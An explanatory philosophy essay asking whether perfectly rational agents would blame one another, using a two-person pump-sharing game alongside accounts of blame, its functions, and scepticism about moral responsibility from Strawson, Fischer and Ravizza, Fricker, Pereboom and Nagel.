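# Whether perfectly rational agents would assign responsibility and blame

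## What do responsibility, blame and perfect rationality mean?

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an act that makes praise or blame for the act appropriate. Blame is the common response to a person who is morally responsible for a wrong. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what moral responsibility requires. For a long time they did so mostly as part of the problem of free will, asking whether anyone can deserve blame if the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do. Another question is how much of the practice of blaming would remain among agents who reasoned perfectly, since people who blame are often angry, hasty or badly informed. Answering it requires moral philosophy, to explain what blame is and when it is justified, as well as decision theory and game theory, the mathematical study of choice by one agent and by several.

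Whether perfectly rational agents would assign responsibility and blame depends a good deal on what those terms mean. Some people would call an unemotional calculator "perfectly rational", while others would use the term for a morally perfect person. "Blame" can mean a judgment of fault, a penalty or a feeling.

### Ann, Ben and the pump

An invented example helps distinguish these terms. Ann and Ben share a water pump. Each season, each of them can check it at a cost of 3. The pump fails with probability 0.9 if neither checks, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if both do. A failure costs each of them 5.

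If neither checks, each expects to lose 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If both check, each pays 3 and expects to lose a further 0.5, which makes 3.5. If only Ann checks, she pays 3 and expects to lose another 2.5, so 5.5 in all, while Ben loses just the 2.5. Measured against neither checking, the four cases look like this:

| | Ben checks | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann checks** | Ann +1, Ben +1 | Ann −1, Ben +2 |
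| **Ann skips** | Ann +2, Ben −1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

Each check lowers the chance of failure by 0.4, which is worth 2 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Whoever checks gives up 3 to produce a total gain of 4, but receives only 2 of that gain. So Ann does better by 1 if she skips her check, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. If both reason this way, each ends up with 0, when each could have had 1 if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

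### Being responsible and being held responsible

Suppose Ann and Ben have promised each other to check the pump, and it breaks. Whatever caused the breakdown is causally responsible for it, whether that was Ben, a small child or a storm. Moral responsibility requires more than causing the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it. Likewise, if Ben checks the pump carefully and cracks a seal that nobody could have known was brittle, he has broken the pump but done nothing wrong.

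Moral responsibility may come in two forms, which Gary Watson distinguished in 1996 in a reply to Susan Wolf. An act is *attributable* to an agent when it expresses her own values. To hold her *accountable* is also to make a demand on her and respond adversely if she fails to meet it. Because adverse treatment hurts, accountability raises questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. Wolf's character JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, grows up to be the same kind of sadist as his father and is happy to be one. His cruelties are fully attributable to him, but Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible for them, because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, deny that accountability requires the ability to see that an act is wrong. They think it is enough that the act reflects the agent's own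 judgments.

Whoever is right about JoJo, the distinction allows an agent to attribute conduct to people without making demands of them. For example, it is useful to know that Ben puts his own ease before his promises, even for someone who asks nothing of him.

There are also two ways of escaping blame, and the usual account of them starts from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". The essay discusses what Strawson called the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) describes these as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show one another. Its example is a passenger on a crowded bus who treads painfully on your toe. It hurts the same whether the passenger stumbled or stamped on purpose, but your resentment should differ.

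An *excuse* shows that an act did not express ill will. Ben might have been in hospital and unable to get to the pump, for example, but Ann can still make demands of him next season. An *exemption* means that we cannot make such demands of the agent at all, as with a small child. (The labels are Watson's.) Strawson thought that we take an *objective attitude* to exempt agents, seeing them as things to manage, treat or train rather than as parties to a relationship.

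The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* recounts that Aristotle had already covered much of the material on excuses. He thought that sailors who throw cargo overboard to save their ship in a storm are not to blame for the loss, and that Oedipus was not to blame for patricide insofar as he could not have known that the man he killed was his father. But Aristotle did not excuse adults for moral ignorance, such as not knowing that murder is wrong.

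### Determinism and desert

Determinism is the thesis that the past, together with the laws of nature, makes every event inevitable, human decisions included. Incompatibilists think that it rules out moral responsibility. In Peter van Inwagen's version of the argument, from 1983, Ben's skipping would be a consequence of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. Neither of those is up to Ben, and so his skipping is not up to him either. (Chance would not rescue him. If a random event in his brain made him skip, he would have no more control over it than over a determined one.)

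Compatibilists think that people can be responsible in a deterministic world. In 1930 Moritz Schlick identified freedom with the absence of compulsion. On his view, Ben is unfree if somebody locks him in the house, and free if he stays at home because he wants to, whatever caused him to want it. This is too simple, since a brainwashed man also does what he wants. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a more durable version, which tied responsibility to the process that actually produces an act. The process has to belong to the agent and respond to reasons. It need not pick up every sufficient reason, but it must pick up reasons in an intelligible pattern, including moral ones. An irresistible compulsion fails this test, but Ben's laziness probably passes, since he would have got out of bed for a fire, and on other days for a promise.

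Sceptics about responsibility mostly target *basic desert*, the idea that people can deserve blame simply for having done wrong, whatever good or bad comes of blaming them. Schlick did without this idea and justified reward and punishment entirely by their effects on later conduct. The standard objection is that his account loses what distinguishes blame from other criticism. If Ben "deserves" criticism only because it is useful for people to know about his faults, then he deserves it in the same way a cracked mug does, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Whether this objection is serious depends on whether anyone deserves anything in the basic sense, which the sceptics deny.

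### What kind of thing blame is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) groups theories of blame into four families, according to what their defenders consider the main component of blame.

Some philosophers think blame is a kind of judgment. J. J. C. Smart thought that to blame someone is to grade their conduct badly, much as one grades apples, while also implying that they are responsible for it. Michael Zimmerman describes blame as judging that there is a debit in the person's moral ledger. But someone can make such a judgment without blaming. For example, a criminal may know that his partner's crime was wrong and still admire him for having the nerve to commit it.

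R. Jay Wallace and others think blame involves an emotion. On Wallace's account, to blame someone is to actually feel resentment, indignation or (towards oneself) guilt. George Sher objects that we can blame Nero for burning Rome without feeling any of these. Wallace can answer that we are then only judging Nero blameworthy, but this begins to look like a decision about how to use the word "blame".

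Sher's own proposal is one of those that explain blame through desires and intentions. He thinks that to blame Ben is to believe that Ben acted badly and to wish, out of a general commitment to morality, that he had not. Scanlon thinks that blame begins with the judgment that Ben has damaged the relationship, and consists in revising one's attitudes and intentions towards him accordingly, for instance by no longer trusting him with the pump. Both proposals seem to leave out reproach. A mother may believe that her son committed a crime and strongly wish that he had not, without blaming him.

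Functional theorists define blame by what it does, such as protesting against a wrong or communicating a demand, rather than by a single mental state. Private blame is a difficult case for them, because when people blame the dead or silently blame their parents for years, it is hard to say to whom they are protesting.

In *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, Brink and Nelkin try to keep what is right in all of this. They say the core of blame is an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the belief that the person is blameworthy. In their view, a person is blameworthy if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong and failed to take it. Blamers are disposed to show anger, protest or demand an apology when circumstances allow, but they can blame someone without doing any particular one of these things. The account handles Nero and the silent child well, but it also implies that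 a rational agent who found fault with someone and was completely indifferent about it would not be blaming them.

That might be a reason to doubt the view, or to doubt that such an agent blames. It is better not to settle this by how we define "blame". Jonathan Bennett, in *Accountability (II)*, lists several things we may do when we regret someone's action, including finding fault with that person, resenting the action and demanding punishment. An agent could have good reason to do one of these without having any reason to do another.

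*Finding fault* is judging that an agent did wrong and had no excuse. *Sanctioning* is imposing a cost on an agent because of what it did. *Resenting* is responding to a wrong with anger, indignation or, towards oneself, guilt. Ann can conclude that Ben broke his promise without excuse but neither sanction nor resent him, as a historian might with Nero. She can charge him a fee for every missed check without asking why he missed it, which sanctions him without finding fault. She can even resent him while knowing that he had an excuse, such as being in hospital. Hanna Pickard has pointed out that people do blame others they know to be blameless.

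These acts do depend on one another. Gideon Rosen, for example, thinks that resentment includes the thoughts that the other person showed an objectionable pattern of concern and that he deserves to suffer for it. If Rosen is right and no one ever deserves to suffer, all resentment is inaccurate. Ann could still conclude that Ben had no excuse, and she could still charge the fee, so long as she charges it only to get the pump checked.

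### Two kinds of perfect rationality

"Rational" is ambiguous too. In one sense, which philosophers call structural, it means coherent. A person is irrational in this sense if she intends to shop today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. We can tell this without knowing whether the shopping is worth doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that using a cleaver is the most violent way, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent. She could become coherent by intending to use a cleaver, but it would not follow that she had any good reason to use one.

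Darwall treated the rules of decision theory in the same way, as demands that an agent's choices fit her own beliefs and preferences. An agent that meets all such demands is a *coherent maximiser*. Its beliefs are consistent, and it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values it sets on the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It can have any ends, so Ann is equally coherent whether or not she cares about Ben's losses. If she cares only about her own, she skips the check, because she would be paying 3 to save 2. If she minds Ben's losses as much as her own, she runs it, because she would be paying 3 to save 4.

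In the other, substantive sense, being rational means responding correctly to reasons. A perfectly rational agent in this sense is *fully reasons-responsive*, meaning it recognises and acts on every reason there is, including moral reasons. Jo does not meet this standard, however well her plans fit together.

The phrase "every reason there is" needs qualifying, because an agent may be unable to know about some reasons. In an example of John Broome's, Lois has no way of knowing that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is hardly irrational if she eats it. Defenders of the substantive sense therefore tend to count only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available. Broome instead reserves the word "rationality" for coherence, whereas Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, argue that there are two deeply distinct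 kinds of rationality. The choice of label matters little for the question of blame, as long as a result proved for one kind of agent is not then claimed for the other.

### If nobody does wrong

Now suppose two fully reasons-responsive agents are in charge of the pump. They have promised to check it, and nothing outweighs the reason their promise gives them, so both check it every season. The pump still breaks one season in ten, and they will want to know which part failed, so causal responsibility is still useful. But neither agent has done wrong, so any finding of fault would be false, and there is nothing to resent or sanction. Even if one of them had acted on incomplete evidence, as Lois did, that agent would not be to blame, because blameless ignorance is an excuse.

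On Fischer and Ravizza's account, responsiveness to reasons makes someone a fit target of blame, so it is odd that someone who responds to reasons perfectly never does anything to be blamed for. If "perfectly rational agents" meant a whole society of such people, the question would be nearly settled, because they would understand blame but never have occasion to blame anyone.

The question stays open for agents who are merely coherent. A self-interested Ben skips the check if he can get away with it, even if he promised to do it, and he makes no error in reasoning. He seems to be at fault if he grasps moral reasons but gives them no weight. If he cannot grasp them, Fischer and Ravizza's condition would exempt him, and Ann could only manage him as she manages the pump. Aristotle would presumably have held him to account anyway.

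The prospect of blame can also affect behavior when no blame ever occurs. Ben gains 1 by skipping a check. If he is certain that skipping would bring him a penalty of more than 1, he checks the pump and never incurs the penalty. He checks because of the prospect of blame, but someone who watched the two of them for many seasons would see none and might conclude that they had no use for it.

A perfectly rational agent may also live among people who are not perfectly rational. Suppose Ann responds to every reason there is, and Ben is an ordinary man who means to check and forgets. Ann has to work out whether forgetting excuses his lapse and whether a penalty would improve his memory. Whether she has any reason to be angry is a further question.

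## What does blame do, and would rational agents need it done?

When Ben forgets to check the pump, Ann may blame him in the hope that he will remember next season. Philosophers have suggested that blame might also serve to protest a wrong, make the wrongdoer understand it, train people to notice moral reasons, or show others what the blamer stands for. Rational agents might keep blaming people for one of these purposes, but only if they still needed to achieve it and had no better way to do so.

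### Influence

The simplest suggestion is that blame gives people a motive to behave differently. Schlick thought that the person responsible for an act is the one on whom such a motive would have to work. In 1961 Smart gave the example of two schoolboys who neglect their homework, one because he is stupid and the other because he is lazy. Threats and scolding will not help the stupid boy, but they may get the lazy one to work, so only the lazy one is worth blaming. The same reasoning excuses Ben when he is in hospital, since scolding could not have got him to the pump.

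A common complaint is that this makes blaming people much like training animals. There is also the practical problem that people may behave well only while they are watched. Queloz, in *The Self-Effacing Functionality of Blame*, imagines someone who tortures kittens and gets only an irritated grunt from a man called Tom. The torturer will probably learn to do it when Tom is not looking. To change what the torturer does when he is alone, Tom would have to get him to see what is wrong with it. A fine has the same limitation. If Ben only fears the fine, he will skip his checks whenever Ann is away.

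### Protest

Pamela Hieronymi starts from the idea that someone who wrongs you implies that it is acceptable to treat you that way. The implication stands until somebody challenges it, and she thinks resentment is such a challenge. Angela Smith thinks blame must be a protest but need not involve any particular emotion. Suppose Ben sells the pump's spare parts and keeps the money, and Ann stops lending him her tools. If she does so only because she expects him to sell the tools too, she is being prudent, but if she does so to contest the idea that he may treat her like this, then on Smith's view she is blaming him.

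This explains why an apology can remove the reason for blame. Smith points out that if a wrongdoer already reproaches herself and is trying to change, her victim may have nothing left to protest against. It also explains why people blame those who will never listen. Matthew Talbert argues that blame can be appropriate even towards someone who cannot grasp moral reasons, such as a psychopath, because his victim can still refuse to accept his contempt for her.

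Silent blame remains a difficulty for the protest account, since protests are normally public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame notes that it may also be impossible to say what a protest is without mentioning blame, which would make the account circular.

### Remorse

Michael McKenna compares blame to a turn in a conversation. The wrong comes first, blame answers it, and the wrongdoer can then apologise, explain or argue back. Miranda Fricker, in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), thinks that this kind of blame aims at remorse, by which she means a painful understanding of the wrong one has done. In her example, you come home from a weekend away and find that your neighbours have not walked your dog, although they promised to look after him. You tell them, with some feeling, that they are at fault. You want them to be sorry for what they did, not just sorry that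 you now refuse to water their plants. If the blame succeeds, you and your neighbours see the matter more alike. They may instead talk you out of your complaint, which also brings your views closer.

Fricker borrows an idea from Bernard Williams to explain how blame can affect wrongdoers who see no reason to have acted differently. When you blame your neighbours for not walking their dog, you treat them as if they already recognised the reason to walk it. If they want your respect, your disapproval will bother them, and they may begin to give that reason some weight. Williams called this a "proleptic mechanism" because you treat people as having a motive before they have it.

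Silent blame raises an obvious objection here too. Fricker replies that people also keep warnings to themselves, yet warnings are still essentially things to communicate. She answers differently for distant cases. When two friends hear about a strike in France, and one blames the managers while the other blames the unions, neither can make anyone in France feel remorse, but they may change each other's minds.

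Fricker worries more about who does the blaming. A father who thinks girls should not be educated can blame his daughter for wanting to go to school. If she cares what he thinks of her, she may come to feel bound by reasons that do not exist. The mechanism by which the neighbours learn to keep their promises works just as well for him.

### Learning to respond to reasons

McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, goes further than Fricker. She thinks people acquire and keep the capacity to respond to moral reasons partly because others hold them responsible. This capacity is a skill, so it comes in degrees and needs feedback. When Ann blames Ben, she asks him either to justify himself or to admit that he ignored a good reason. If he admits it, feels remorse and commits to doing better, she forgives him, which makes him more confident that he can. If he is indignant instead, they argue about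 who has misjudged the matter. When the exchange goes well, at least one of them becomes better at recognising reasons.

McGeer offers this partly as a solution to a puzzle. Suppose that Ben was fully able to keep his promise when he stayed in bed. It is then hard to see why he did not. If the explanation is some glitch outside his control, he seems to deserve sympathy more than condemnation. McGeer avoids this by interpreting "you could have done otherwise" as a kind of encouragement. Ann is telling Ben that he has what it takes, which helps to make it true. To be responsible, he only needs to be susceptible to such treatment. McGeer has developed this approach with Philip Pettit, and Manuel Vargas defends a related one, in which the practice of blame as a whole is justified because it makes people more responsive to moral considerations.

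McGeer says that Ben deserves blame because he deserves the feedback that helps him develop as a person. This doesn't answer whether he deserves to suffer for what he did. The feedback probably doesn't have to be blame, either. Fricker allows that where accusations only cause more resentment, it may work better to tell people how their behavior affected you without accusing them.

### Showing where you stand

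All of these accounts concentrate on the wrongdoer or the victim. Shoemaker and Vargas (2019), in *Moral torch fishing*, argue that the function of blame is to signal the *blamer's* commitment to a set of norms. If Ben accuses a neighbour, Carl, of neglecting another pump, Ann learns about Ben's commitment to the norms. She can take the accusation seriously because Ben risked retaliation from Carl by making it. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* points out that blame can also harm the target and the community, as well as the critic.

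But much blame requires almost no sacrifice, as when someone condemns a stranger among friends who already agree. Kogelmann and Wallace, in *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility*, observe that expressions of resentment and the like are often what economists call cheap talk, from which a rational listener may be unable to infer anything about the speaker's intentions. Hypocrites exploit this. According to Piovarchy, in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, they advertise commitments they do not have, and other people have a strong interest in exposing them because otherwise the signal would stop being reliable. Someone who keeps a grudge private also signals nothing to others.

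### If everyone responds to every reason

Now suppose that Ann and Ben are both fully reasons-responsive. Since neither does wrong, neither has anything to protest or feel remorse for. They do not need the threat of blame either, because each checks the pump for the sake of the promise and would do so even if nobody ever found out.

Ann and Ben also do not need blame to build their capacity to respond to reasons, because that capacity is already complete. McGeer might object that even highly skilled agents need feedback, since people keep renegotiating moral norms as circumstances change. A new kind of seal could indeed make it unclear what counts as checking the pump, but Ann and Ben can deal with this by exchanging information and arguments. If Ben has not heard that the new seals need tightening, Ann can tell him, and he will tighten them. He does not need the emotion in blame, which in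 Fricker's account is there to jolt someone who does not understand or does not care.

They might still be unable to see that they can trust each other, so they would have reason to signal that they are trustworthy. But if everybody else is also fully reasons-responsive, Ben has nobody like Carl to condemn and must show his good faith in some other way.

### If nobody can see anyone's motives

Coherent maximisers who cannot see one another's motives can still influence one another through sanctions, because a large enough penalty will keep Ben from skipping. Protest alone will not move him unless he cares what Ann thinks. Williams's mechanism works only if Ben wants her respect, and if he wants it only for the benefits, he has a reason to fake remorse. McGeer's approach has a similar problem, because coherence does not require an agent to change its ends when someone disapproves of them.

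Signalling does better. Suppose that Ann and Ben are about to share the pump indefinitely, and that Ann will check it every season until Ben first skips, and never again after that. Some villagers are patient and value each season's payoff at 0.8 times the previous season's. The others are impatient and value it at only 0.2 times. If Ben is patient and always checks, he can look forward to

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

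Skipping at once would get him 2 in the first season and nothing afterwards, so he checks. If he is impatient, always checking is worth only 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 to him, so he skips.

Ann is patient but cannot tell whether Ben is. If she starts to check, she gains 5 if he is patient and loses 1 if he is not. If one villager in ten is patient, she expects 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, so she does not start. A patient Ben then loses a partnership worth 5 to him because he cannot prove that he is patient.

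Now suppose Ben can first accuse Carl in public, and expects to lose 3 from Carl's retaliation. If the accusation persuades Ann to start checking, a patient Ben gains 5 − 3 = 2. An impatient Ben would get 2 − 3 = −1, so he keeps quiet, and Ann can tell the two apart. If the expected loss were less than 2, a patient and an impatient Ben would both accuse Carl, and Ann would learn nothing. If it were more than 5, neither would.

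Ann learns that Ben will go on checking, which is all she needs to know. She does not learn whether he cares about promises. The example depends on her interpreting the accusation this way, since Ben would not bother to accuse anyone if she took no notice. Ben could also have shown that he would go on checking by publicly burning firewood worth 3 to him. But blame also identifies the rule he means to keep, and it may get Carl to look after his pump.

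But the arithmetic would be the same if Carl had done nothing wrong. Rational villagers would therefore want evidence before they let an accusation count in Ben's favour. Otherwise, people might accuse anyone to send a signal. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how real communities similarly set standards of evidence for blame and expect people who express it to back it up.

### Useful blame of the innocent

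Smart faces the same difficulty. If blame is justified by its good effects, they can justify blaming an innocent person. Smart excused Ben because scolding a man in hospital does not get him to the pump. But scolding him might well influence the other villagers, especially any who were thinking of pretending to be ill. H. L. A. Hart made this point against utilitarian accounts of excuses in criminal law.

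One reply is that such schemes rarely do good in the long run, because people find out. Smart did not think this removed the problem entirely. In 1973 he discussed a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot, and admitted, unhappily, that a utilitarian might have to accept this. Vargas can reply that usefulness has to justify only the general practice, and that a practice with a rule against blaming the innocent will work better than one without it. This doesn't explain why someone should follow the rule when breaking it would do more good.

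How serious the objection is depends on what "blame" means. Ann can sanction Carl for the sake of the effects while knowing that he is innocent. This would be unjust but coherent. Finding him at fault, however, is a judgment, and she cannot make it for the sake of its benefits, because they are not evidence that he is guilty. (Money offered to her for believing that the pump is sound would be the same wrong kind of reason.) Even a ruthless maximiser whose beliefs follow the evidence could only pretend to find him at fault.

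### Can blame survive an understanding of its function?

Queloz thinks that blame is useful but that its usefulness is not what justifies it. He asks whether there could be a society with what he calls "bare blame", which people regarded purely as a tool. The person who blames could easily regard it that way. Ann might not care about promises at all and still see that life goes better if Ben keeps his. But if Ben thinks her blame is unjustified, it may frighten or annoy him without making him feel remorse. And he cannot think that its usefulness alone justifies it, because it is not useful until it has worked on him, and by then he cares about his promise and so already thinks that breaking it justified the blame. Since people who blame others are sometimes blamed themselves, the practice works only if they generally think that wrongdoing justifies blame. Queloz calls the function of blame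 "self-effacing", because blame serves it only when people have other reasons for blaming, and this in turn explains why they have those reasons.

Queloz thinks that people can safely know the function of blame if they take it to *explain* why they blame one another, but not if they take it to *justify* their doing so. If Ann decides that only the effects of blaming Ben could justify it, his broken promise becomes a useful pretext, and she will find it harder to take seriously as a reason. Queloz calls this the alienation effect.

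Other philosophers have tried to make room for both ways of thinking. McGeer, following Pettit, suggests that Ann could ignore the effects in everyday life and consider them only when something warns her that the situation is abnormal. Dale Miller thinks resentment is resilient enough to survive occasional reflection. Queloz answers that if reflection cannot change our attitudes, it cannot improve them either. He also follows Williams in saying that the question is what thorough reflection would support, not what our habits can withstand. This reply is strong in the case of perfectly rational agents, who could not rely on habit or inattention to keep the two ways of thinking apart.

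Queloz may exaggerate the conflict, though. Suppose Ben knows he is forgetful and asks Ann to scold him whenever he misses a check. He accepts the scolding because it is useful, and it works. Queloz could point out that Ben already cares about his promise, so breaking it also justifies the scolding. But in that case the two justifications seem compatible.

An agent with full insight into itself could therefore keep blaming people if their wrongs really are good reasons to blame them. It would judge fault on the evidence and consider the effects when deciding whether to say anything. Queloz accepts that blame can be justified and still not be worth expressing. The kind of blame he describes would not work among maximisers who know that none of them cares about anything moral, because nobody would feel remorse. But his argument covers only blame used to make people care about moral reasons.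 A penalty can deter Ben whether or not he thinks it is fair, and Ann learns most from Ben's accusation of Carl when she and Ben both understand exactly why he made it.

The remaining possibility is that wrongs are not good reasons for angry, remorse-seeking blame, perhaps because nobody deserves it. If so, an agent with full insight could not go on blaming others this way without noticing the mistake, though most people could.

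## Does blame rest on a mistake?

Sceptics about moral responsibility think that nobody ever deserves blame in the basic sense, simply for having done wrong. Spinoza and Nietzsche held versions of this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* lists Galen Strawson, Derk Pereboom, Neil Levy and Gregg Caruso among its recent defenders. If the sceptics are right, an agent who made no mistakes would never blame people on the grounds that they deserved it. Most sceptics no longer rely on determinism, which may well be false. They argue that chance would not make anyone responsible either.

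### Nobody makes himself

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, defends what he calls the Basic Argument. (He is P. F. Strawson's son.) Suppose that Ben stays in bed instead of checking the pump. Applied to him, the argument goes as follows:

1. Ben does what he does because of the way he is, mentally speaking: his values, preferences and character.
2. To be truly responsible for what he does, he must be truly responsible for the way he is, at least in the respects that explain what he does.
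3. To be truly responsible for the way he is, he must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making himself so.
4. He could only have made that choice in the light of values and preferences he already had, so he must be truly responsible for those as well.
5. The same is true of whatever led him to choose *those*, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

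Strawson accepts that people can change. Ben might spend years training himself to get up early. But his wish to change, and his success, would depend on the character he already had, and ultimately on his genes and upbringing.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that God could justly send some people to hell and others to heaven. He has also described it as the kind that could make punishment fair even if the punishment did no practical good, which is basic desert. He says that without it, punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the colour of their hair.

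Robert Kane tries to stop the regress by appealing to chance. Suppose Ben lies awake, torn between keeping his promise and staying in bed, and nothing determines which he will choose. He has reasons for both, so he will act for his own reasons either way, and the choice will help form his character. No earlier cause settles the choice, so there is none for which he must also have been responsible. Strawson replies that if chance settled it, Ben was merely lucky or unlucky.

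Most critics reject premise 2 instead. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, observes that Strawson supports it mainly by claiming that it is part of ordinary thought. Hartman thinks ordinary thought requires much less. On his account, a child who has just become able to understand reasons and act on them is responsible to a very small degree, even though she didn't choose those abilities. Her choices then shape her character, which makes her a little more responsible for it and for what she does next, until she is fully responsible.

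Hartman concludes that premise 2 is either false of the responsibility people believe they have, or true only of a kind that nobody ever believed in. It seems doubtful that nobody believed in that kind, since many people have thought that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if no good comes of it.

Hartman's example of the child doesn't quite show what could make such suffering fair either, because her first responsible choice still depends on a character she was given. But Strawson has not shown that fairness requires more than the ability to understand reasons and act on them. He reports that only two of his students in fifteen years rejected the argument, though many philosophers who have thought about premise 2 for longer do not find it obvious.

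Strawson also explains why his conclusion is hard to believe. In his example, you are about to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note when you see someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. What you do next seems entirely up to you, even if you accept the Basic Argument. He leaves open whether any rational, self-conscious agent must experience choice this way. Even if a perfectly rational agent did, it would not have to treat the experience as evidence against his conclusion.

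### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's argument uses four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning selfish enough that he decides to kill White. He is often selfish anyway, but he would not have killed her without the button.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to kill White.
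- **Case 3.** Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4.** Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom designed all four cases to meet the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. Plum has no irresistible desire to kill White, and he does not act out of character. He endorses the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons, and he can generally control himself in the light of moral ones. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

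1. No difference between the four cases matters to whether Plum is responsible.
2. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
3. So he is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else whose actions are determined.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that, in every case, causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision. He argues separately that undetermined decisions would not give us the control we need either.

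Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility offers a way to reject premise 1. They distinguish the power to do otherwise from *guidance control*, which depends only on how an action actually came about. Harry Frankfurt's example shows why guidance control might be enough for responsibility. Black wants Jones to shoot Smith, and will interfere with Jones's brain if Jones seems likely to back out. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems responsible for it.

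An agent has guidance control when the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the agent's own. The process responds to reasons only if there is at least one possible situation in which the same process would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. An agent comes to own the process over time, through what Fischer and Ravizza call taking responsibility. As Ben grows up, he learns that his choices affect the world and that other people can fairly react to them, and he comes to see himself accordingly. Plum never took responsibility for a process that depends on somebody else's button, so he lacks guidance control in Case 1, while Ben has it when he stays in bed.

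A sceptic can answer this kind of reply by repeatedly changing the example. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, calls the reply "soft-line" and expects it to fail eventually, because in principle neuroscientists could give Plum whatever a compatibilist requires. Pereboom has revised his cases. In the 2001 version of Case 1, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment, and critics objected that this left him with no agency at all. By 2014, the neuroscientists intervened only once, by pressing a button.

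Turyn thinks that even this makes a difference. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping keeps it from breaking as it normally would. Likewise, the button leaves Plum able to decide based on reasons but interferes with his use of that ability. Determinism does not interfere like this. If it did, we would have to say that something had protected every fragile glass that happened to survive a fall. However, Turyn accepts that Plum is responsible in Case 2, where the programming only made him the person he is, so this reply does not answer the argument for anyone who finds that unbelievable.

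McKenna accepts premise 1 and challenges premise 2. He begins with Case 4, in which Plum is an ordinary man who can feel remorse, resentment and gratitude. We cannot assume either that this Plum is responsible or that he isn't, since that is the question at issue. If the cases do not differ in any way that matters, the question is just as open in Case 1. McKenna is therefore willing to accept that even a thoroughly manipulated agent could be responsible, though he claims only that it is not clear that Plum isn't.

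This weakens Pereboom's argument without refuting it. McKenna admits that thinking about the hidden causes in Case 1 gives incompatibilism some support. The strength of that support depends on whether our reaction to the button is more reliable than our reaction to an ordinary selfish murderer, which we cannot determine from the four cases.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed a similar case in *Causality and Moral Responsibility* (13 June 2008). He supposed that an alien had created Lenin, knowing that Lenin would enslave millions. Yudkowsky thought that Lenin would still be a jerk, and the alien a bigger one, as long as Lenin made his decisions with an ordinary human brain and no alien mechanism overrode them. A person's deliberation is one of the causes of what happens, so earlier causes do not mean that somebody else made the decision.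 This view is close to that of Turyn, who holds Plum responsible when neuroscientists designed him but not when they interfere with his decision. But a sceptic can agree that Lenin was a jerk without accepting that he deserved to suffer for it.

### Luck

Thomas Nagel's argument from luck, first published in 1976, does not need any neuroscientists:

1. People do not deserve blame for anything that is due to factors beyond their control.
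2. What people do, and what comes of it, is due to factors beyond their control: how their actions turn out, the situations they face, the characters they start with and the causes that act on them.
3. So nobody deserves blame for anything.

Suppose two people drive equally recklessly and only one hits a pedestrian. Most people blame that driver more, although it was luck that nobody stepped in front of the other. Some of this extra blame may reflect bias rather than considered judgment. We could ignore results and blame both drivers equally. But suppose two judges would both take a bribe, and only one is ever offered one. If luck makes no difference, the judges are equally to blame too, and so are many people who have done nothing terrible only because they never had the chance. Michael Zimmerman accepts this. If we also discount luck in character, it is hard to see what anyone could be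 blamed for.

Nagel left the problem as a paradox. In 2011, Levy drew the sceptical conclusion that no differences between people make one deserve better or worse treatment than another. He considered the reply that people can take responsibility for the characters they start with by changing them, but argued that their efforts to change either express those characters or depend on luck at the time, such as which considerations occur to them.

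The best reply is that premise 1 requires too much control. Fischer points out that Ben cannot do anything unless the sun keeps shining and no meteorite destroys the earth, neither of which Ben controls. Yet nobody concludes that Ben has no control over whether he gets out of bed. He needs control over his actions but not over everything that makes them possible.

Hartman adds that sceptics generalise from the wrong examples. Severe childhood trauma is bad luck, and it can excuse people because it damages their ability to understand and act on moral reasons. But Ben also acquired this ability by luck, and luck of that kind makes responsibility possible. Other traits that people have by luck, such as an ordinary fondness for sleep, do not damage the ability. An excuse based on trauma therefore does not extend to everyone who did not choose their character.

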